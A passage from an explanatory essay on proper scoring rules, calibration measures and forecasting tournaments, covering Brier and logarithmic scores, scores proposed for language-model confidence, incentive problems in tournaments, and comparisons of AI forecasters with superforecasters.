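| Probability stated for a wrong answer | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
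| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier loss can't exceed 1, and a system that states 90% confidence in a wrong answer already loses 0.81. The logarithmic loss for a wrong answer has no maximum, and it grows by 2.3 points each time the system divides its stated chance of error by ten.

The penalties for misreporting differ in the same way. Suppose a system believes 0.99 but states 0.999. Under the Brier score, it loses 0.00008 points on average, exactly as much as if it believed 0.5 and stated 0.509. Under the logarithmic score, it loses about 0.014 points on average, nearly ninety times as much as it would for stating 0.509 while believing 0.5. Neyman therefore recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters. For example, a company that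 insures dams needs to know whether the annual risk of failure is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### Averaging over every threshold

Proper scores are closely related to rubrics with a threshold *t* for answering. Suppose a grader gives *t* points for abstaining, and a simple program answers whenever the stated probability *q* is at least *t*. To make the exact value of *q* matter, the grader can average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

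The program answers at all thresholds up to *q*, earning *y* at each, and abstains above *q*, earning *t*. The average is

*qy* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = (1 + *y* − (*y* − *q*)²)/2.

(The two sides are equal because *y*² = *y* when *y* is 0 or 1.) The last term in the bracket is the Brier score, so a system gets the highest average by stating its honest probability. On the ten questions, honest reports earn 0.732 points per question, stating 0.5 throughout earns 0.682, and claiming certainty earns 0.614, which is the system's accuracy.

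The extra *y*, which gives credit for being right, matters when the system chooses the answer as well as the probability. Under the Brier score alone, a system could give an absurd answer to every question, state a probability of 0 and get a perfect score. With the extra *y*, the absurd answer earns 0.5 points, while an honest report on the most likely answer earns (1 + *p*²)/2 on average, or 0.82 points on question 4, where *p* is 0.80. Developers can use the same combination as a reward in training.

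A grader can also average the version that deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The average over all thresholds is *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The expected score is *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is again highest at *q* = *p*.

The two averages differ even though the reward and the penalty create the same incentive at any one threshold. This is because converting rewards into penalties stretches the scale by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99. An even average of the penalty version therefore gives much more weight to the high thresholds, where only a nearly certain system should answer.

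Joyce reports a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that, in effect, describes a large class of proper scores as averages of this kind with different weights, so choosing among them means deciding which thresholds matter most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which is large near both 0 and 1, and the averaged penalty uses 1/(1 − *t*), which is large only near 1.

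### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the averaged penalty, which they call the Behavioral Alignment Score, as a test of whether a language model's stated confidence is a good guide to when to use its answers. Joyce (2009) had already listed the same formula, written as a loss (1 minus the score), as an example of a measure that treats true and false claims differently.

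The score has a maximum of 1 and no minimum. On the ten questions, honest reports earn 0.374 per question, and stating 0.5 every time earns 0.232. A system that always states a probability of 0 scores 0, because it would abstain at every threshold above 0.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions from SimpleQA, medical exams (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME), and to state their confidence in each answer. None of the models is among today's leading ones. The table gives accuracy, then the score, for five of the twelve.

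| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9%, −0.48 | 92.1%, 0.76 | 66.7%, 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0%, −0.66 | 91.0%, 0.74 | 75.0%, 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4%, −1.30 | 91.3%, 0.70 | 11.7%, −5.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4%, −2.97 | 84.0%, 0.57 | 8.3%, −3.81 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9%, −1.63 | 80.0%, 0.47 | 5.0%, −1.68 |

All twelve models scored above 0 on the medical questions and below 0 on SimpleQA, where each would have scored higher by stating zero confidence in every answer. More accurate models tended to score higher. On AIME, however, GPT-4o got more than twice as many answers right as Mistral Small but scored far lower, because it stated much higher confidence in its wrong answers.

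A few extreme statements can dominate these averages. To avoid infinite losses, the paper lowers every stated confidence above 0.9999 to that figure, so a model that gives 100% confidence and is wrong loses 8.2 points. With a cap of 0.99, it would lose 3.6. The size of the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Small therefore depends partly on the choice of cap.

The logarithmic score's sensitivity to extreme claims reveals differences that other measures don't show. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA and nearly the same average gap between confidence and accuracy. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

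Two simple changes raised the scores. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely, raised Llama's score to −0.25 on SimpleQA with little change in accuracy. Rescaling its stated confidence to match the results on 1,000 other questions brought the score to 0.024. However, a model that stated 19.4%, Llama's accuracy in the main test, for every answer would score about 0.020. The rescaling removed the overconfidence but left numbers that hardly helped to separate Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. The same calculation gives similar results for the other four models whose confidence was rescaled.

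Wu and colleagues argue that their Behavioral Alignment Score suits answer-or-abstain decisions better than the logarithmic score because it penalizes underconfidence much less. Suppose two models each give one right and one wrong answer, and one states a confidence of 0.999 for both answers while the other states 0.001 for both. The two models have identical Brier and logarithmic losses, but the Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 for the first and about 0 for the second. This difference makes sense if a system abstains when its confidence is low. In practice, the Behavioral Alignment Score and the logarithmic score ranked models very similarly, since overconfidence was far more common than underconfidence.

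### Beliefs that do not fit together

So far, we have scored each probability separately. Adding up the scores for a set of beliefs can reveal a fault that no single belief shows.

Suppose a system gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, and whichever one it is, the total Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Giving 0.5 to each would reduce the loss to 0.50 in both cases. The system could therefore have known, without learning anything about the claim, that other numbers would score better.

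The same thing happens when the numbers are uneven. With 0.8 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation, the loss is 0.20 if the claim is true and 1.00 if it is false. Lowering both by 0.1, so that they add up to 1, reduces these losses to 0.18 and 0.98.

Geometry explains why this always works. The two probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a square. The true outcome is one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the Brier loss is the squared distance from the point to that corner. The diagonal between these corners contains all the pairs that add up to 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the point to either corner is its squared distance from the diagonal plus the squared distance along the diagonal to that corner. Moving the point perpendicularly onto the diagonal removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so the loss falls whichever corner is the true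 one.

Philosophers say that the new beliefs accuracy-dominate the old ones. Bruno de Finetti noted the essential step in captions to diagrams in 1965, and Joyce turned it into an argument about rationality in 1998. He argued that for every set of degrees of belief that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate however things turn out, and that no set that obeys them is dominated in this way. If he is right, a concern for accuracy is enough to show that rational degrees of belief are probabilities, without appeal to bets. Norton cites a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends the first claim from the Brier score to other strictly proper scores.

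Full beliefs are different, because under Easwaran's scoring an inconsistent set, such as the one about the lottery tickets, can escape domination.

The linear score, by contrast, can favor absurd beliefs over sensible ones. Joyce considers a fair die and someone who gives each face a probability of 1/6. On every possible roll, that person loses an average of 10/36 per face under the linear score, while someone who is certain that no face will come up loses only 6/36.

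### Norton's objection

Norton argues that these results merely reflect the choice of score. He replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers. For a claim and its negation, the dominating numbers he calculates still add up to 1. With three or more possible outcomes, though, the argument fails even for a power of 2.01 or 1.99.

Suppose exactly one of three horses must win, and the evidence favours none of them. If the grader cubes the distance between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the winner, 0 for the others) and adds the results, someone who gives each horse 1/3 loses 0.370. Someone who gives each horse 0.414 loses only 0.343, whichever horse wins, although those probabilities add up to 1.24. With 28 outcomes and a power of 4, giving each outcome 1/4 beats giving each 1/28, whichever outcome occurs, although the probabilities add up to 7.

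All these scores measure closeness to the truth in some sense, since they fall as a belief in something true gets stronger. Norton concludes that accuracy alone does not support the laws of probability. The argument for those laws depends on choosing one of the few scores that favour them, which makes it circular.

Joyce defends the choice with two premises. The first is that rational people should not expect other beliefs to be more accurate than their own. Someone who did would have a reason to distrust the beliefs that led to that expectation, like someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The second is that a good score should not rule out any set of probabilities in advance, because someone could know that those were the objective chances. For a fair die, for example, 1/6 for each face is reasonable. Together, the premises imply that the score must be strictly proper.

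Norton replies that the second premise favors probabilities by requiring a score to leave room for them but not for other degrees of belief. With this requirement, which seems modest, the theorem rules out all the others. He also rejects the assumption that a degree of 0 must mean certainty that a claim is false. In the Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of representing uncertainty, a person with no evidence can give 0 to both a claim and its negation.

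I think the charge of circularity is too strong in one respect, because the die supports the second premise without relying on the conclusion.

 

Someone who doesn't know the laws of probability can see that 1/6 is a sensible degree of belief for each face of a die, and can object to a score that rules it out. But Norton is right that this does not show that sensible degrees of belief must be probabilities in every other situation, including those with no known chances.

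The objection matters much less for grading. Norton accepts that proper scores are harmless when an evaluator has asked for probabilities and wants to know whether they are honest or match the outcomes. A system that states 0.6 for both a claim and its negation on such a test still unnecessarily loses 0.02 points.

### Choosing among the proper scores

Strictly proper scores all have the same best report, but they can rank imperfect systems differently. Suppose two systems assess the same hundred claims, of which 97 are true. One states 0.999 for every claim and the other states 0.90. The first has the better Brier score, 0.030 against 0.034, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.171 against 0.208, because the logarithmic score penalizes the first system's three errors far more heavily than the Brier score does.

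One argument for the Brier score comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, whom Norton quotes. Selten imagines two theories, one of which is right, and someone who follows the wrong one. He thinks it fair that the person's loss be the same whichever theory is wrong. The Brier score meets this requirement because the loss from misreporting is (*q* − *p*)². Stating 0.99 when the right figure is 0.5 loses 0.24 points, and so does stating 0.5 when the right figure is 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake loses 1.61 points and the second 0.64.

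Norton claims that Selten's argument rules out every strictly proper score, and uses it to show how a natural-sounding requirement can mislead. This seems to be a misreading, because Selten's formula gives the extra loss from a wrong report, which for the Brier score is exactly the squared gap. The argument's actual weakness is that fairness between theories may not be what a user needs. If false certainty is more dangerous than excessive doubt, the unequal penalties of the logarithmic score are an advantage.

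Neyman notes that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score, apart from changes of scale, that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. If the day is sunny, Skylar's forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain has a Brier loss of 0.14, the sum of the squared gaps for all three outcomes, while a forecast of 70% sun, 30% cloud and no rain has a loss of 0.18. The logarithmic loss is 0.36 for both. Some people see this as an argument for the logarithmic score because they think forecasters who gave the truth the same probability should get the same score, while others think the rest of the forecast matters too.

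Joyce offers a different test. Someone knows that an urn holds nine white balls and one black, and gives a probability of 0.1 to drawing the black one. The ball drawn is in fact black. An adviser who knows this must decide whether to recommend a pill that randomly raises or lowers that degree of belief by 0.01. On average, the pill worsens the person's score under the Brier and logarithmic rules but improves it under the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. Joyce finds it objectionable that beliefs could improve through changes unconnected with evidence, but he treats the requirement that a score rule this out as optional. The person taking the pill doesn't know which ball was drawn, and so would expect it to worsen their score even under the spherical rule.

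These arguments don't single out one score for all purposes. Choosing a score by its weights on thresholds is more practical, because an evaluator who knows how people will use the probabilities can give more weight to the thresholds at which they will act. Wu and colleagues prove that the honest report is still the best one under any such weighting, as long as almost every threshold has some weight.

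### A score designed not to be proper

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, thinks that an evaluator should also look at where a model puts the probability it does not give to the right answer. Suppose two models each give the right option 40%. One spreads nearly all the rest over wrong options, while the other gives 39% to "I don't know". Burns regards the second as more trustworthy. His Distributional Correctness Score is, in its basic form,

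(probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for complete abstention. The first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12.

The score is improper. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model's beliefs assign them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model reports those numbers, it scores 0.2 when the first answer is right and −0.2 when the second is, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 1 and 0 instead, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. With two answers and no abstention, the score therefore rewards exaggeration just as the linear score does.

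However many answers there are, the best report is complete certainty in the most likely one if its probability is above 0.5, and complete abstention if it is below. On the ten questions, that means claiming certainty on the first six and saying "I don't know" to the last three, for an expected total of 3.88 points. A one-point penalty for wrong answers produces the same strategy and total. A model trained to maximise the score would therefore stop showing the differences between distributions that Burns designed the score to measure.

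Burns says the score is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". He thinks it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct, because a benchmark question, unlike tomorrow's weather, has a fixed answer. But a model can be uncertain about a fixed fact, and its degrees of belief about many such facts can be well or badly calibrated.

Burns applied the score to six small models on twelve benchmarks, using the probabilities the models assigned to each option rather than any they stated in words. On half the benchmarks, all six models scored below 0, which he interprets as a tendency to hallucinate. The highest average score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

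The negative scores are weak evidence of overconfidence, because the score also falls when a model is openly unsure. A model that gives 25% to each of four options favors none of them but scores −0.5. An even spread scores −0.8 over ten options and 0 over two. The results partly follow this pattern. All six models scored below 0 on HellaSwag and GPQA, which have four options, and on MMLU Pro, which has up to ten, while scores on the two-option tests COPA, PIQA and Winogrande were mostly just above 0. A low score may therefore mean that a model was sure of a wrong answer, or that it spread probability over the options instead of assigning it to "I don't know".

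## Forecasting tournaments and the choice of questions

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who has to answer a given question and wants the best expected score on it does best by reporting their true beliefs. Forecasting tournaments usually change both conditions. Entrants choose which questions to answer, and organisers give prizes or titles to those who finish near the top. Either change can make a different strategy better for the entrant, even under the Brier or logarithmic score.

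### Choosing easy questions

Suppose a tournament ranks forecasters by their average Brier score on the questions they chose to answer. In the ten-question example, an honest forecaster who answers everything expects an average of 0.150. One with the same knowledge who answers only question 1 expects 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, and so looks about fifteen times better.

The truth ratio had the same weakness, but a system gaming the Brier score would choose slightly different questions. Its best answer to question 10 is probably wrong, yet its expected Brier loss on that question is 0.09, the same as on question 3. It would avoid questions with a probability near 0.5.

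One fix is to require an answer to every question and fill in any that are missing. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with people on questions about the future, does roughly this. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that models must forecast at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that missing forecasts are entered as 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.25 points, and an honest forecast never has a higher expected loss, so a model can't expect to gain by skipping a question.

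Requiring forecasters to answer every question suits programs better than people. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company Good Judgment complains that the human forecasters in ForecastBench had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but people who must answer every question may well answer some carelessly.

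### Scores relative to other forecasters

Good Judgment also runs a public site, GJ Open, where people can skip questions. According to the 2023 version of GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site compares each forecaster's daily Brier score with the median score of everyone with a forecast standing that day. For each question, it averages the differences and multiplies the average by the share of days on which the forecaster took part, then adds up the results. A skipped question counts as 0.

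Easy questions no longer help under this rule, because if everyone states 0.99, everyone's relative score is 0. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports it honestly expects to beat a median forecast of *c* by (*p* − *c*)². (GJ Open adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.) Someone who gives a claim 0.70 when the median is 0.50 expects to gain 0.04 points, while someone who gives 0.99 when the median is 0.95 expects to gain only 0.0016. Forecasters therefore have a reason to focus on questions where the median seems wrong. Their rank also depends on who else takes part.

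Metaculus, another public forecasting site, publishes two scores based on the logarithmic rule and explains them in its *Scores FAQ*. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, stating 0.5 earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. An honest forecaster expects about 92 points when 99% sure of the answer and 0 when 50% sure, so a high average may come from easy questions, and a high total from answering many of them.

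The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. The Peer scores on a question add up to 0, so a forecaster can gain points only by outscoring someone else. A forecaster who knows nothing about the question can do this by copying the Community Prediction, a median of the forecasts that is more accurate than most of them. For this reason, the Community Prediction is hidden at the start of many tournament questions.

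Under an older Metaculus scoring system, forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who wanted points would have forecast on every such question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an objection by Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo that the score correctly rewarded the choice of probability, but not the decision to forecast at all or the effort put into it. Metaculus stopped using these points as its main score in late 2023.

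The essay *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* reviews GJ Open's measures and concludes that nearly every way of keeping score introduces distortions, is easy to game or is hard to interpret.

### Questions that close early

Both sites score forecasts over time, which creates another problem when an event can end a question early. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that GJ Open's scoring rule is not proper, and at least one reason is clear from the published rules.

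Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within two months. The minister has a 20% chance of resigning at the end of the first month and, if still in office, a 20% chance of resigning at the end of the second. The honest forecast during the first month is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36.

GJ Open averages the daily scores up to the day the question closes. If the minister resigns after one month, the first month's forecast determines the whole score. Otherwise it determines half. The weight on "yes" is 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.28, and the weight on "no" is 0.64 × ½ = 0.32. The best first-month forecast is therefore 0.28/0.60, or about 0.47. During the first month, a forecaster gains by overstating the chance of a resignation, which is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36.

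Metaculus avoids this by counting the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as 0 in the average. The first month then always has half the weight, and 0.36 is the best forecast again. Oddly, this means that someone who correctly predicts an early event receives a small score.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Comparing forecasters works poorly if they answered different questions at different times. New language models come out every few weeks, but the people in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it stopped using plain Brier scores for this reason and now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from each score.

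If one honest system answers questions 1 to 5 of the ten and another answers 6 to 10, their expected average Brier losses are 0.103 and 0.196. Subtracting *p*(1 − *p*), the expected loss that even an honest report can't avoid, leaves both at 0. But an evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate the difficulty from someone's forecasts.

ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The tournament leaderboard measures the difficulty of these "market questions" by the squared error of the platform's forecast, or price, on the day forecasts are due. A model's adjusted score is therefore its Brier score minus the market's, and a negative score means the model beat the market.

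This adjustment is neutral only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. A set with many such questions would inflate most entrants' adjusted scores. Dominus calculated that the human forecasters' mix of questions made almost no difference to their score.

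The leaderboard converts these results into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always stating 0.5 gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. A reader objected that on a single question this reduces to the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction but replied that the ranking is unaffected. Taking the square root after averaging doesn't change the order of the averages.

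ForecastBench calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of the current questions back to the adjusted score, so the index can change even if the forecasts don't. The human forecasters had made no forecasts since 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the pool of questions had become harder.

### Prizes for rank

Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that an event has a probability of 0.6. Ben reports 0.6, and whoever has the better score wins the whole prize. If Ana also reports 0.6, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If she reports 0.7, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 60%, even though exaggerating worsens her Brier score by 0.01 on average. The same strategy works in a longer contest if she matches Ben on every other question.

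If Ben expects this, he can report 0.8, and Ana can then do better with 0.9. The process stops when both claim certainty, because anyone who then reports less wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 40% chance, while a tie gives each a 50% chance of winning. With three contestants, the process doesn't stop there. If two claim certainty, the third has a one-in-three chance of winning by joining them and a 40% chance by reporting something lower, so people who hold the same belief can submit very different forecasts.

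Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, write that most real forecasting settings rank people and give prizes only to the best. In the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, the top 2% received the title "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. Sempere and Lawsen found that the 2021 Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities to reach the few places that won prize money, and discouraged them from sharing information with rivals.

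The remedy that Witkowski and colleagues propose is to turn proper scores into lottery odds. Let each forecaster's reward *R* be 1 minus the Brier loss. With *n* forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own *R* − average *R* of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1 and are never negative. Each forecaster's chance of winning increases linearly with their own proper score, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. If Ben reports 0.6, Ana has a 50% chance of winning if she also reports 0.6 and a 49.5% chance if she reports 0.7.

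For a contest with many questions, the organiser can run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as learning the outcome of one question would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. However, the lotteries make the result depend more on luck. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.05 better than the other's, she wins each lottery with probability 0.525, which gives her about a 69% chance of the prize over 100 questions and about 94% over 1,000.

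Metaculus chose a different compromise in March 2024. It ranks forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, with lower weights for closely related questions. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Metaculus describes this method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

Squaring scores rewards variance as well as skill, because the average of a squared number is the square of its average plus its variance. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.80, everyone else says 0.60, and the forecaster has 600 points from other questions. The leaders had roughly that many two weeks before the end of the 2026 summer Metaculus Cup, according to a leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. If the other shares of the pool stay fixed, the forecaster maximizes the expected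 prize by reporting about 0.83. The gain over reporting 0.80 is less than 0.1%, so the rule is very nearly proper for that forecaster.

A forecaster with only 50 points should instead report 0.999, the highest probability Metaculus accepts. If the forecast turned out wrong, even the honest report would push their total below 0, so a bolder report wouldn't leave them any worse off. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who rank low or entered a short tournament.

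### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper splits the expected loss into (*q* − *p*)² and *p*(1 − *p*), and assumes that the forecaster cannot change the second term. Some public forecasts change it. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely.

Suppose the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the published forecast. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability that results from publishing it. But the expected Brier loss is

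(0.2 + 0.5*q* − *q*)² + (0.2 + 0.5*q*)(0.8 − 0.5*q*) = 0.20 + 0.1*q*,

which is lowest at *q* = 0. The forecaster's best strategy is to declare failure impossible while believing, correctly, that it then has a probability of 0.2. The accurate forecast would lose 0.24 points instead of 0.20, because it makes the outcome harder to predict. The logarithmic score forbids such an extreme report but has the same fault. Its best report is about 0.18, which leads to a failure probability of about 0.29.

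*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects its outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after reporting. If the effect is limited in size, a specially designed proper score can bring the best report as close as desired to an accurate one for yes-or-no questions, but no proper score can do this in general for questions with three or more outcomes.

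One family of such scores gives e^(*Kq*) × (1/*K* + *y* − *q*) points, where *y* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. The constant *K* controls how steeply the stakes rise with the stated probability. In the bank example, the best report is 0.4 + 1/*K*. With *K* = 10, the forecaster reports 0.50 and the true probability is 0.45. With *K* = 50, the figures are 0.42 and 0.41. But when *K* is 50, the score gives a threshold of 1 about 5 × 10²¹ times as much weight as a threshold of 0. A few high-probability forecasts would dominate the total, so these scores are of little use in a tournament.

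### Language models against superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate found no significant difference (p = 0.41), which is weaker than showing that they are equal.

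According to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the competing company Lightning Rod, superforecasters were still first overall earlier that month. Cassi had moved slightly ahead on market questions, which make up half the benchmark. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. The other half is generated automatically from data such as share prices, and looking up past figures helps a great deal in answering it.

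On market questions, though, the tournament entrants see the market price. Dominus calculated the score of a forecaster who only repeated the price in the prompt, which is ten days older than the price used for scoring. The table gives the Brier Index on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
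| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models scored about 16 points higher when they saw the price, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without that correction. Most of an index in the seventies therefore reflects information that the benchmark supplied, and only about five points reflect the forecaster's own judgment.

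The human data are also limited. They come from one round of forecasts by 39 superforecasters, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The institute says its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round.

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, as reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the professionals did better.

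| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the four earlier seasons but in neither season of 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so either side could have been slightly better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The bot team's score also depended on which bots were chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

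On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* identifies the winner as a bot built by Jeffrey Liang, who estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds took part, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

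The Cup and FutureEval also reward somewhat different abilities. In the Cup, points depend on how accurate a forecast is throughout a question's life, which favours anyone who can revise hundreds of forecasts whenever there is news. Metaculus doesn't require updating in FutureEval. Frequent updating may therefore explain part of the bots' success in the Cup, and it also helps users who want a current forecast. Bots cannot win the Cup's prize money, so the incentives created by squaring the scores don't apply to them, although their makers may still care about finishing first.

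### Pitfalls in testing model forecasters

Waiting for real events is slow, so developers often test models on past questions. They can give a model a snapshot of old information, change its instructions and rerun it as often as they like. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that outcomes can leak into such tests. A model's training text may include the answer. A search limited to older pages may return one that has since been updated, or rank pages by what later turned out to matter.

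The choice of past questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2024 whether an event would happen before 2030. A 2026 test that includes only resolved questions can include this one only if the event has already happened. A model that notices the pattern can answer "yes" without foresight. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers aren't yet known.

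Live questions can still be unrepresentative. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already consider their outcomes nearly certain. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. One adds that if enough AI systems are tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

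A long list of questions may also contain little independent evidence. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on one election, and each resolves "yes" if a candidate with a 60% chance wins. An honest forecaster who states 0.6 throughout has an average Brier score of 0.16 if the candidate wins and 0.36 if not. One who states 0.9 throughout scores 0.01 or 0.81. The exaggerator's expected score is worse, at 0.33 against 0.24, but the exaggerator scores far better when the candidate wins, which happens 60% of the time. The difference would then be highly significant in a statistical test that treats the questions as independent. A developer who tries many versions of a bot on such a set and keeps the best will probably keep one that exaggerated in the direction of the actual result.

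Forecasts about AI raise this difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts think the forecasting method fails in this field. Others suggest that the misses since 2022 may amount to a single correlated error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. The misses would then be much weaker evidence against the forecasters than the same number of independent errors.

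## Calibration error used as a score

A Brier score combines calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match frequencies, with how much the system knows. Evaluators often want to measure calibration alone, because someone who hears "70%" needs to know whether to take the figure at face value. They usually use the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE describes forecasts reasonably well if nobody tailored them to it, but a system can bring it close to zero by giving every answer the same probability.

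### Bins, gaps and weights

To calculate the error, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability. In each bin, the gap is the distance between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of all *N* answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / *N*) × |average stated probability − share right|.

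Suppose the honest system in the ten-question example gets questions 1 to 5 and 7 right and the other four wrong. The table uses five equal-width bins.

| Stated probability | Questions | Average stated | Share right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 5 and 6 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
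| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 7 and 8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Under 0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an error of 0.106. The same answers give an error of 0.014 with a single bin and 0.246 with ten bins of equal width. Within a bin, too much confidence in one answer cancels too little in another, so splitting a bin can raise the error but never lower it. With ten bins, question 6 is alone in its bin and has a gap of 0.60, but one wrong answer given 60% doesn't show bad calibration.

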